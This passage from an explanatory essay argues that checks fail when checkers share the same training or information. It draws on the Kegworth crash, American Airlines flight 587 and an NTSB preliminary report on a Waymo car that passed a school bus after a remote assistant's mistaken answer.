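But two pilots can also have the same gap in their training. In January 1989 a Boeing 737-400 crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. A fan blade had broken in the left engine, and the crew shut down the healthy right engine. British investigators found that the combination of heavy vibration, noise and a smell of fire was outside both pilots' training and experience. The shaking happened to ease when they reduced power on the right engine, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis. Passengers and cabin staff had seen signs of fire on the left, but nobody told the pilots.

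The second pilot was little help as a check because both pilots had similar training and were looking at the same instruments. The people in the cabin had different information and could have corrected the error. Similarly, in Elaine Bromiley's operation, a nurse fetched the right equipment, rather than any of the three consultants. Adding someone with a different view of the problem helps a crew more than adding people with the same training, but only if the others listen.

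Standard training can create a shared error. The exercise that the NTSB criticised after the crash of American Airlines flight 587 was part of the airline's training programme, so other pilots there could have learned the same false lesson about turbulence. Errors are still less uniform among pilots than among copies of the same software, because each pilot combines a course with their own earlier flying, and some will doubt what an instructor tells them.

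Waymo's remote assistance pairs a machine with a person, whose weaknesses should differ from the machine's. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case where this arrangement failed. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet determine the cause.

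Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo moved. Their drivers had trained separately, but they all made the same mistake. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it would have stayed there if it had not requested the assistant's input. Requiring such cars to wait unless both the software and the assistant are confident that they can go might have prevented this error. But it would also make cars wait longer when the assistant is right, and long waits blocked the streets during a power cut.
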